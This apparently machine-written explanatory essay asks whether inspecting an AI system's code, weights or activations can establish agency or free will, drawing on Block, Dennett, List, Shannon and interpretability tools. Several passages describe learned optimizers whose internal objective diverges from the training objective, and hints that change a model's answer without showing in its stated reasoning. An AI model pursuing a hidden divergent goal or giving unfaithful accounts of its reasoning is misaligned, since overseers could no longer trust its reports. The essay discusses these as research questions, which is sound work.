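# Can inspecting an AI system's programming show that it has agency or free will?

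## What counts as agency, free will and inspection

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, and its makers can read all of it. They can print the instructions, copy every stored number, and stop the machine partway through a calculation to see how far it has got. Nobody can do this with a human brain. A newcomer may reasonably ask why people still argue over whether such a system pursues goals or chooses freely, instead of inspecting it to find out.

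The question is hard partly because pursuing a goal and choosing freely are different things, and philosophers disagree about what each requires. It is also hard in practice because anyone who inspects a modern AI system finds mostly numbers.

### Agency and free will

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states that represent the world. Someone exercises agency when she walks to the kitchen because she is thirsty and believes there is water there, but not when her heart beats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory, on which a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. The philosopher Donald Davidson showed why the theory needs the condition "in the right way" with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and intends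 to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His grip loosens as he intended, but he has not performed an action. An onlooker cannot see this, because what went wrong happened between the intention and the hand's movement.

Some philosophers find this starting point too demanding. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that using human intentional action as the model makes it hard to account for simpler forms. The encyclopedia reports a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that grants minimal agency even to bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and keep themselves alive. The proposal requires a metabolism but no mental states, so today's computers don't qualify, however sophisticated their programs are.

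Free will is an agent's capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls it "a significant kind of control over one's actions" and identifies two parts of the idea, the freedom to do otherwise and self-determination, which means that the action comes from the agent. Accounts differ on how much of each is necessary. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List requires agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

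An agent can lack either strand of free will, alternatives or self-determination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She has a goal and can tell the puppies apart, so she has agency, but she could not have picked up the blond one. (A philosopher who thinks free will needs no alternatives could still call her choice free.) The second case, about self-determination, comes from Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper on persons is discussed in notes from Pomona College. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. He knows where to get the drug and goes and gets it, which is agency by any ordinary standard. But he acts on a desire he would rather not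 have, so for Frankfurt his will is not free. Even proof that a machine has a goal would therefore not settle whether it has free will.

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the world in the distant past together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists hold that free will could not exist in such a world. They argue that nobody could have done otherwise if only one future is possible, or that a person is not the ultimate source of her action if conditions before her birth guaranteed it. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Some argue that a person whose action was fixed by the past was still able to act differently, in the sense that matters for free will, while others say free will does not require that ability. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% of respondents described themselves as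 compatibilists. Determinism does not raise the same problem for agency, at least on the standard theory, because a desire can cause an action whether or not something earlier caused the desire.

### What a reader finds on opening a machine

Inspection means examining a system's source code (the instructions that programmers write), its weights or its activations. Weights and activations are two kinds of number, explained below using the example of a language model. A behavioural test uses only what the system does in response to inputs or changes in its surroundings. How much inspection can reveal depends heavily on the system.

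A thermostat is about the simplest candidate for agency. In an old mechanical one, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. In a digital one, code compares the measured temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Inspection reveals the whole mechanism within a minute, but people can still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent. It also fits a description on which it "believes" the room is too cold and "desires" it to be warmer. Looking at the mechanism again won't resolve doubts about that description, because they concern what a belief is.

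A hand-written chess program is more complex. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how to build one before any machine could play the full game. The program relies on a scoring function, a formula that gives any position a number. A pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king is worth 200, more than all the other pieces combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other loss. Each side also loses 0.5 for every weakness in its pawn formation and gains 0.1 for every legal move it has. The score is White's total minus Black's.

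To choose a move for White, the program lists every legal move and every reply Black could make to it, and scores the resulting positions. It gives each move the lowest of its scores, on the assumption that Black will choose that reply, and plays the move with the highest result. In a small example of Shannon's, White has three moves whose worst outcomes score +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first. To look further ahead, it repeats the same step. It cannot search to the end of the game, because Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that there are about 10^120 possible games, far too many for any computer to examine.

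If this program has a goal, a reader can point to where it is written. Shannon wrote it himself, including the weights of 0.5 and 0.1, which he admits are rough estimates. A reader can also change it. With the queen's value set to zero instead of 9, the program will give up its queen for a pawn. The representation of the board is just as easy to find, since Shannon stores each square as a number from −6 to 6 according to the piece on it.

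A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), adding that token to the text and predicting again. The program can be very short. In *microgpt*, a project of February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python, a programming language. The code splits text into tokens, defines the network, adjusts it in training and then generates new text. Karpathy says everything else is efficiency. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a commentary on the code, concedes that reducing the technology to 200 lines may oversimplify it, and commercial systems do run far more code. But the only goal a reader would find in Karpathy's file is an instruction to make better predictions of the next token during training. One line near the top also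 fixes the starting point of the random number generator, so that even the "random" steps come out the same on every run, which is relevant to incompatibilists because they hold that free will cannot exist if everything is determined.

The model's response to a question depends on its weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They begin as random values. The training program feeds in a passage of text, compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the text and the rule for adjusting the weights, and later rounds of training shape the model's conduct further, but nobody writes the values. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the size of a fairly small modern example: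 gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion weights in 24 layers (successive stages of calculation), in a file of 12.8 gibibytes. About 3.6 billion of them are used to produce any one token. A person reading one weight per second would need more than 660 years to read them all, and would not find a number with a stated meaning, like Shannon's 9 for a queen.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and successive layers use their weights to transform those lists. The activations change with each input, even though the weights are fixed after training.

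Someone can have all these numbers without understanding them. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that one could write down a whole language model as a single complete and correct formula and be no closer to explaining why it gave a certain answer. A reader also can't label each neuron (one of the network's small computing units) with its meaning, because one neuron often helps to encode several unrelated concepts, and a concept is usually spread over many neurons.

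### Probes and activation patching

Researchers have therefore built tools for the job, and two of them come up constantly in arguments about what goes on inside AI systems.

A probe is a small model trained to read information from another network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know if a language model tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to sort the recordings into singular and plural. Then she tests it on sentences that were not in its training data. If it sorts those correctly too, the activations probably contain that information.

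A probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe may also pick up a pattern that only happens to occur alongside the feature it is meant to detect.

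Activation patching deals with the problem of use by interfering. It replaces some of a network's activations with others to see whether its output changes. Millière and Buckner's example has three runs:

1. The researcher gives the model the text "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. She gives it "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin".
3. She gives it the German text again, but at one chosen place in the network she swaps in the activations saved from the French run.

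If the model now answers "Paris", or gives it a much higher probability, the activations at that place carry information that helps produce the answer. If nothing changes, she tries another place. She can repeat this across the network to map which parts matter for the behaviour.

These tools bear on agency because agency requires states that represent the world. Millière and Buckner give three tests for calling a pattern of activations a representation: it must carry information about something, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting that thing. A probe tests only the first condition, though patching can provide evidence for the second. Both tools require someone to have thought of what to look for, which is easy with capital cities or plural nouns but much harder with a goal that nobody has put into words.

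### Several descriptions of one machine

Even a perfectly understood machine has more than one true description. Shannon's computer runs on elementary orders such as "A 372, 451, 133", an instruction to add the numbers in boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. At a lower level, electricity moves through circuits. At a higher level, an algorithm lists moves, scores positions and compares the results. A spectator at the chessboard may say that the machine gave up a knight because it was after the queen. All these descriptions can fit the same few seconds of activity. Agency and free will are terms from the spectator's kind of description, while inspection starts from the circuits, the orders or the stored numbers. Anyone who wants to settle the question by inspection therefore has to explain how facts about those parts support a conclusion about agency or free will.

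The chess program's programmer started from an algorithm and translated it into instructions, so much of the work of identifying the algorithm is already done. No one did this for the language model. Training produced its numbers directly, and researchers have to recover the algorithm afterwards, if there is one simple enough to state. Millière and Buckner place most current work of this kind at the algorithmic level, between the hardware and the description of the system's goals.

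Behavioural tests skip the lower levels. In chess, a tester sets up positions and notes the replies. This is attractive when the inside is 20.9 billion numbers, but it can miss a large difference. Shannon also considered, and dismissed as unfeasible, a machine with a "dictionary" that lists a move for every possible position, roughly 10^43 of them. If someone could fill such a dictionary with the moves that the searching program would make, the two machines would play identical games. Only looking inside would show that one weighs up positions while the other, which philosophers call a lookup table, looks up answers.

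There are broadly four views on whether a difference like that matters. Some people hold that agency depends on the internal process, so two systems that behave exactly alike can differ in whether they are agents. Others, including List, hold that a system counts as an agent, and perhaps a free one, if treating it as one best explains what it does. A third group holds that a program only carries out its makers' instructions, and that any agency or freedom in its behaviour belongs to the makers. A fourth thinks the answer depends on facts outside the program, such as whether the system has a living body to maintain.

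## The view that the internal process decides

Some philosophers hold that Shannon's searching program and his dictionary of moves would differ in the respect that matters even if they played identical chess. The best-known argument for this view concerns intelligence rather than agency. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as well as a person but, he argued, had no intelligence at all.

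### Block's machine

Block was arguing against a way of thinking that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool. He cited a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

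So Block dropped the judge and gave his opponents a stronger position. If someone could define a "sensible" reply without circularity, conversational intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a questioner might type. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He speaks of a capacity because a paralysed person, or one pretending to be stupid, can think without showing it.

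Block contrasts this with psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances while only one of them thinks. Block needs only one example to prove psychologism, a system with the full capacity for conversation but no intelligence.

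Block limits the conversation to an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write what one person, Block's Aunt Bertha, might say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

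The programmers have already prepared for every question that fits into an hour, so a cleverer question won't expose the machine. It gives sensible replies in the conversation that takes place and would have given them in any other of that length. A longer test would only require a longer list. Block admits that this falls slightly short of copying a real person, but the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to predict exactly what she would say.

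Yet the machine only matches text and prints what comes next. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

This argument seems to rule out intelligence in any program, since every program has programmers. Block replies that if people build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence will be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents did a great deal to produce it. He adds in a note that his machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its wit is borrowed. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by accident,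 without programmers.

Block also extends the example beyond typing. If an agent's senses can deliver only a finite number of distinguishable signals in a given time, programmers could in principle list every sequence of sights and sounds. A robot with such a list could act as a person would in any situation.

### The size of the table

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and guesses that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are roughly 10^1500 possible conversations of that length.

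A smaller version of the machine stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, arranged as a branching tree. By Block's figures, it needs 10^15 replies for the judge's first remark, 10^30 for the second and 10^60 for the fourth, which is already more than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10^50). A five-minute conversation might have six questions and six answers, and for the sixth question the machine needs 10^90 replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

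No real chatbot can be this machine. The file for gpt-oss-20b, the language model described earlier, is about 14 billion bytes long, so it could not hold even one byte for each of 10^15 opening remarks.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. To make the machine less fantastic, he suggests that the test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, or that the machine could combine a smaller store of replies with tricks like Weizenbaum's. But he concedes that these changes only postpone the explosion in size.

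In *The Turing test as interactive proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) agrees that Block's machine is conceivable but denies that this helps Block much. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers that establishes something with only a tiny chance of error. Shieber argues that the Turing test can work in this way. On very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a system that passes can't be a memorised table, so its behaviour reveals something about how it works inside. (A related conjecture in AI safety research is that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.) Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument against the test succeeds.

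Shieber seems to be right about any machine that a person could actually test. But his argument makes behaviour good evidence about the internal process without making the process irrelevant. Block had already made this point in reply to Daniel Dennett, who otherwise defends judging minds by what they do. Dennett had proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this definition includes a condition on internal processing, and so accepts psychologism.

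Size also rules out only a pure lookup table. A much smaller system could memorise a great deal and fill the gaps with shortcuts, which is a more realistic suspicion about a language model.

### Whether the fault lies in the behaviour

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. On his account, the example even supports a version of behaviourism, the view that facts about behaviour settle facts about the mind. Ben-Yami follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". If so, inspecting the machine's processing is not what shows that it can't think.

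This objection is compatible with Block's stipulation that the machine's replies are all sensible, because using language involves more than producing the right words. Someone who says she is cold will usually fetch a cardigan, for example, but a machine that only types does nothing like that. That version of the objection doesn't apply to Block's robot, which would fetch the cardigan. A behaviourist could instead say that the machine isn't really talking, because it only relays, like a recording, words that other people composed before the judge arrived.

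That reply is better, but it depends on the history of the words, and the machine that formed by accident has no such history. Anyone who thinks the accidental machine is as mindless as the original has a reason to side with Block. Still, it is hard to have firm intuitions about an accident that produces sensible answers to every possible question, and a committed behaviourist might reasonably decline to judge the case.

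### From intelligence to agency

Block's conclusion is about thought, and agency may require less than thought. Does the argument carry over?

On the standard theory of action, the internal process seems to decide whether a system has agency. Suppose a robot controlled by a lookup table walks to the kitchen and pours a glass of water. It makes those movements because one entry in the table pairs them with everything it has seen and heard so far. No part of the robot stands for the water or for wanting a drink. Unlike Davidson's climber, whose intention caused his movement in the wrong way, the robot has no intention at all.

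Changing the number that stands for a queen's value in the searching chess program changes how it plays in every game. The chess dictionary contains no such number. To produce the same change, someone would have to find and rewrite every entry that the new value affects. This is a good reason to say that the searching program contains a goal, while the dictionary contains only the results of someone else's pursuit of one.

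*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 AI safety paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. It states that this is a property of a system's internal structure, not of its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to. The optimizer was the person who searched for a design that would do the job. Shannon's searching program is an optimizer by this definition, and his dictionary isn't, although filling it in would take an optimizer.

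The definition matters for trained networks because training is itself a search for weights that score well on an objective people chose. The resulting network may also run a search of its own, with an objective that may differ from the one used in training. Researchers have since reported signs of planning inside some networks. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a network uses in its own search from its "behavioral objective", which is the one an observer would infer from what it does. Even an object that runs no search, such as a brick, has a trivial behavioral objective.

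In their example, a system learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and training rewards it for reaching a door. The system might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Either kind of system would behave perfectly in all the training mazes, and the two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

This gives a more modest reason to look inside than Block's example does. Block's machine would always behave as a thinker would, whereas a tester who thought of painting the doors blue could tell the two maze-runners apart by their behavior. But nobody can test every situation in advance, and someone who could read the objective inside the network wouldn't have to.

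Finding a search and an objective inside a machine would be evidence of agency at most, so free will needs a further argument. If free will requires agency, as List holds, then a lookup table has neither.

### The case applied to language models

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They based this on its written responses to tasks inspired by research on human intelligence. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues that such tests provide much weaker evidence of intelligence when the subject is a machine.

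A psychologist may test whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief, for example about where the cookies are. A crow may bend a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. In both cases a sceptic could say that the behaviour is mimicry or a fixed routine. Grzankowski thinks we are entitled to dismiss this objection because evolutionary biology and the study of brains give us reason to think that whatever produces intelligent behaviour in adult humans has a counterpart in children and, to some extent, in crows. We know nothing comparable about a language model, which runs on silicon and has trained on an enormous quantity of text. He argues that a test that is good enough for children therefore isn't automatically good enough for GPT-4, because we also rely on this background knowledge when we interpret children's results. He does not claim that silicon can't think.

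Amir Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, makes a similar criticism of AI evaluation as a whole, comparing it to psychology under behaviourism. From 1913, when John Watson published the movement's manifesto, until the late 1950s, many psychologists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. They could record a child saying "goed" but had no good way to explain it, because the child is applying an internal rule. Konigsberg says today's benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have the same limitation. An AI system can reach the same correct answer by reasoning, memorising or exploiting quirks in the wording, and the score doesn't show which it did.

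Konigsberg's evidence includes experiments in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. In some conditions, this lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, now an old model, and some other models by more than 20 percentage points. That suggests the models were not simply doing the arithmetic. But the researchers only changed the input and watched the output, so this was a behavioural test. One of Konigsberg's best examples from psychology was also a behavioural test. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. People took about one second longer to answer for every 60 degrees between the drawings, as if they were turning the object in their heads. The history of psychology therefore supports a milder claim than Block's, that counting right answers is not enough but more probing behavioural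 tests can reveal a good deal about the process.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning is of limited help because the stated reasoning is just more output. Konigsberg cites experiments in which a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, changed the model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. AI researchers do have an advantage over Watson's successors because they can examine the weights and activations directly.

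Grzankowski hopes researchers will find internal states that a system uses because of what those states mean. He takes the idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske. For example, a creature might have a brain state that reliably occurs when fruit is overhead. If the creature learns to reach up whenever it is in that state, because the state goes with fruit and reaching is rewarded, the state has come to represent fruit and helps explain why the creature reaches.

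Grzankowski discusses two networks whose internal workings researchers have examined. One is GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody, it supplied the missing last word, "Mary", as if it understood what giving involves. Wang and colleagues traced the answer to a procedure that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Grzankowski calls this "a dumb process".

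Grzankowski is more impressed by a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of earlier moves. They found activations that corresponded to the state of the board. When they altered these activations as if changing a piece, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. If that interpretation holds up, he thinks the network shows a real spark of intelligence.

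### Which process would count

His verdict on GPT-2 Small depends on the judgement that crossing out repeated names doesn't amount to understanding a sentence. Most people will probably agree, but that judgement didn't come from inspecting the network. Someone has to decide which processes count as agency before an inspector can report whether a machine is an agent.

Block avoided this problem. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and he wishes he could say more about what richness is. He also insists that there need be no single right process. If we met Martians who talked and behaved like us, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent merely because their minds worked differently. His argument doesn't require a positive account of which processes are intelligent, just as someone can reject a definition on which paper clips are alive without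 having a full theory of life. But inspection meant to show that a system is an agent does require a positive account of which processes make something an agent.

The available accounts conflict even on simple machines. Shannon's chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches through moves and scores them. It does badly on Grzankowski's approach because its symbols get their meaning only from the engineer's design. The results are reversed for the Othello network. It formed its own representation of the board, but Li and colleagues did not find a search for good moves, and they had trained it to make legal moves, not to win. Two inspectors using different accounts could therefore agree on every number in both machines and still reach opposite verdicts on each.

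It would be natural to require both features, since agency involves goals as well as states that represent the world. Neither machine would meet that requirement on the evidence just described. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

The representation half of the problem is in better shape. Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

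- The state carries information about that thing.
- The system is able to use the information.
- Using it enables behaviour towards the thing that holds up when conditions change slightly.
- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

Researchers can investigate these conditions with probes and interventions. Yetman argues that language models rely at least partly on such representations and not wholly on memorised material, but leaves open whether the representations amount to beliefs or understanding.

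Block's verdicts show how hard it is to decide which internal processes amount to thought. Near the end of the 1981 paper, he imagines a robot whose computer contains a complete description of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would say, which the robot then says. The processing is complex, but Block doubted that the robot would have any thoughts. Shieber reports that by 2002 Block thought this claim went too far. The robot was imaginary, so he hadn't changed his mind by learning more about how it worked.

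## The view that the best explanation decides

Philosophers who look for agency in a system's internal processes disagree about which processes count. Another approach is to judge whether a machine is an agent by how well attributing a goal to it explains its behavior, compared with rival explanations. Suppose Shannon's chess computer gives up a knight and wins a queen, and someone prints out every elementary order it carries out along the way. A reader could check every line and still be unable to say why the computer gave up the knight. A spectator who thinks it was trying to win the queen can explain the sacrifice and has a fair chance of predicting the next move.

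Defenders of the approach point out that a low-level description of a human being wouldn't show an agent either. List quotes Dennett's description of a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism". If finding only mindless parts ruled out agency, nobody would be an agent. Nobody studies neurons to find out why a friend voted as she did, and economists, historians and judges explain conduct by what people believed and wanted. List argues that if they gave up such explanations, they would have to treat people like air molecules in a gas.

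People often dismiss chatbots by describing how they work and adding the word "just", as in "they are just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this a fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. They also consider a stronger argument, that text prediction fully explains everything a chatbot does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that chatbots understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But a sceptic can avoid this dilemma by explaining only the words on the screen, which both sides accept. If text prediction accounts for every word without mentioning beliefs or aims, there is less reason to think chatbots have them. Cappelen and Dever are right, though, that nobody knows how to give such an explanation in full.

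### Dennett's three stances

The idea of settling such questions by explanation owes most to Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the system's actual state and the laws of nature, according to the definitions in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. Taking the design stance means relying on knowledge of the system's design, often without looking inside. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe in its situation and what it wants, and predicting that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

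Dennett applied all three stances to a chess-playing computer. In theory, an opponent could predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but the calculation would take far longer than the game. An opponent with a copy of the program could work through it by hand, which is easier but still hopeless against a good program. The practical method, which requires no knowledge of the code, is to assume that the machine knows the rules and wants to win, and then look for its best move.

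For Dennett, this kind of success is enough, because anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system. He says that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not a computer can be conscious (quoted in Stephen Stich, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011).

The definition seems too broad. A lectern stays where it is, so one can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay there. As *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains, Dennett therefore stipulated that a system has beliefs and desires only if making many reliable predictions about it *requires* the intentional stance. The lectern doesn't meet this condition because physics predicts its behaviour at least as well.

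But whether the intentional stance is needed depends on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict, days ahead, the ink marks that record the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index, without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. They don't need the stance, so it may seem that from their point of view people have no beliefs. Dennett's answer, in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, is that the Martians would miss what different cases have in common. A broker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or by a nod across the room, and the market will respond in much the same way, but the Martians would calculate each case separately.

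### From definition to evidence

Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus. It is an objective fact about what is inside a person, and outsiders can often guess it correctly. On the second, having a belief is more like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. The first view gives us a reason to inspect a machine's internals, since a blood test can correct a guess about a virus. On the second, inspection could not show that a machine lacks a belief, just as no scan could show that a person lacks style.

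Dennett wanted a position between the two, and List's is closer to the comparison with a virus. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, but denies that being an agent is the same as being successfully explained in this way. He notes that a driving licence indicates that its owner can drive, but having a licence isn't the same as being able to drive. Similarly, he takes the fact that gravity explains a great deal about how things move as evidence that gravity really exists.

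The change affects whether Block's talking machine counts as an agent. Treating the machine as Aunt Bertha predicts its remarks very well, so Dennett's original definition seems to include it. But List can say that the machine isn't an agent even though it gives every sign of being one, because evidence can mislead.

Cappelen and Dever also write that if Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the bare possibility that he is innocent does nothing to weaken the case against him. Likewise, they argue, imagining a machine that talks without thinking does nothing to weaken the evidence that ChatGPT understands questions. To make a case, a sceptic would have to find a feature that the imaginary machine lacks, show that minds need it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

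Their evidence is ordinary observation. They argue that ChatGPT answers questions, that answering a question is an action, that actions normally have intentions behind them, and that anything with intentions has goals. None of these steps is certain, but all are reasonable in everyday life, and they lead to the conclusion that ChatGPT is an agent without any examination of its activations. They think a theory of agency can wait, just as a biologist can find frogs to study before working out what makes something a frog.

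The weak point is the claim to have recognized a mind in a language model. Cappelen and Dever estimate that people correctly tell things with minds from things without them well over 99% of the time. But that record comes from judging things like other people, dogs and refrigerators. A language model trains on an enormous amount of human writing, so it would show many of the usual signs of a mind whether or not it had one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a reply to their book, holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, the habit of reading human qualities into other things. Cappelen and Dever concede that people might be detecting something that usually goes along with a mind, such as being human, in which case their record would be no guide to machines. They doubt this because readers readily attribute minds to fictional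 creatures with very strange bodies, but that is weak support, since an author has already decided that those creatures have minds.

### List's three conditions

List holds that a system has free will if and only if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He checks for each by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to attribute it to the system. He intends these conditions to match distinctions that courts already draw. For example, someone who plans a crime normally meets them, while a sleepwalker who hurts someone does not.

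An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. Neither definition mentions feelings, and he holds that an agent need not be conscious, though some critics disagree. The test for agency is whether beliefs and desires explain the system's behavior better than its low-level workings do.

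A sceptic may say that a language model has no stable beliefs, because it gives inconsistent answers when users reword a question. Following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List replies that a system trained only to predict text may still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. Similarly, a person travelling from Prague to Toronto isn't aiming at true beliefs, but she needs some to get there. List's case for agency in AI systems already makes some use of inspection, since he also cites researchers who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

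List argues that intentional explanations of a system's behaviour assume alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that the system could take. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from and picked one by comparing them in light of her preferences. An engineer who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping assumes that it could have stopped. List concludes that if the best explanation of an AI system has this form, the system has alternative possibilities, even if its underlying program is deterministic.

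If the condition is checked this way, it adds little to intentional agency. Any system whose behaviour is best explained by its beliefs and desires will have options, because the explanation itself describes it as having them. It is harder to tell whether the system could really have taken an option that appears in the explanation.

### Causal control

Causal control is the most demanding condition and the most useful one for an inspector. It requires that the agent's own mental states, such as its intentions, make the difference to what it does. List calls a mental state the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if things were otherwise) are true:

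1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. If he did not intend to vote yes, his arm would stay down. If he did intend to at another, similar meeting, his arm would go up. His intention therefore passes both tests. The exact state of every neuron in his brain is too specific to pass both. If one neuron had fired a moment later, that exact state would not have occurred, but he would still have intended to vote yes and raised his arm.

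The same tests apply to a goal in an AI system. Suppose an assistant that books train tickets chooses a slow train, and someone suggests it did so because it aims to keep the fare low. If that is right, it would have chosen differently without that aim, and it will also pick cheap trains on other routes and days as long as it has the aim. A rival explanation is that it always takes the first train on the list, and the railway's website happens to sort trains by price.

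A tester can rule out the rival explanation without looking inside the system, by shuffling the list. It is harder to find out what the assistant would have done without the aim. If the user typed an instruction to save money, the tester can delete it. If the aim came from training, she has to find the state inside the network that embodies it and change that state without changing anything else. She also has to identify the state by something other than the bookings. If "aims to keep the fare low" meant only "books cheap trains", it would be trivially true that the assistant would not have booked a cheap train without the aim.

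Inspection is therefore relevant even to this view, which seemed not to need it. List himself says we must ask whether the variables that control a system's actions are always at the level of the algorithm, or sometimes at the level of representations and goals. Reading the program instruction by instruction won't answer that question. Activation patching comes much closer, because it can test the first counterfactual directly.

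The condition also clearly distinguishes Shannon's two chess machines, because a stored goal controls the searching program's moves, while the dictionary contains no goal. List's account gives the same answer as Block's here.

List could reply that people don't need to examine a colleague's brain to know that her intentions control her arm. He observes that giving people information and reasons usually influences them more effectively than interfering with their brains. If an AI system reliably responds to new information by changing its behaviour in sensible ways, that is also evidence of such control. But the evidence is weaker than it would be for a person because, as Grzankowski notes, people already know a good deal about what produces such behaviour in one another.

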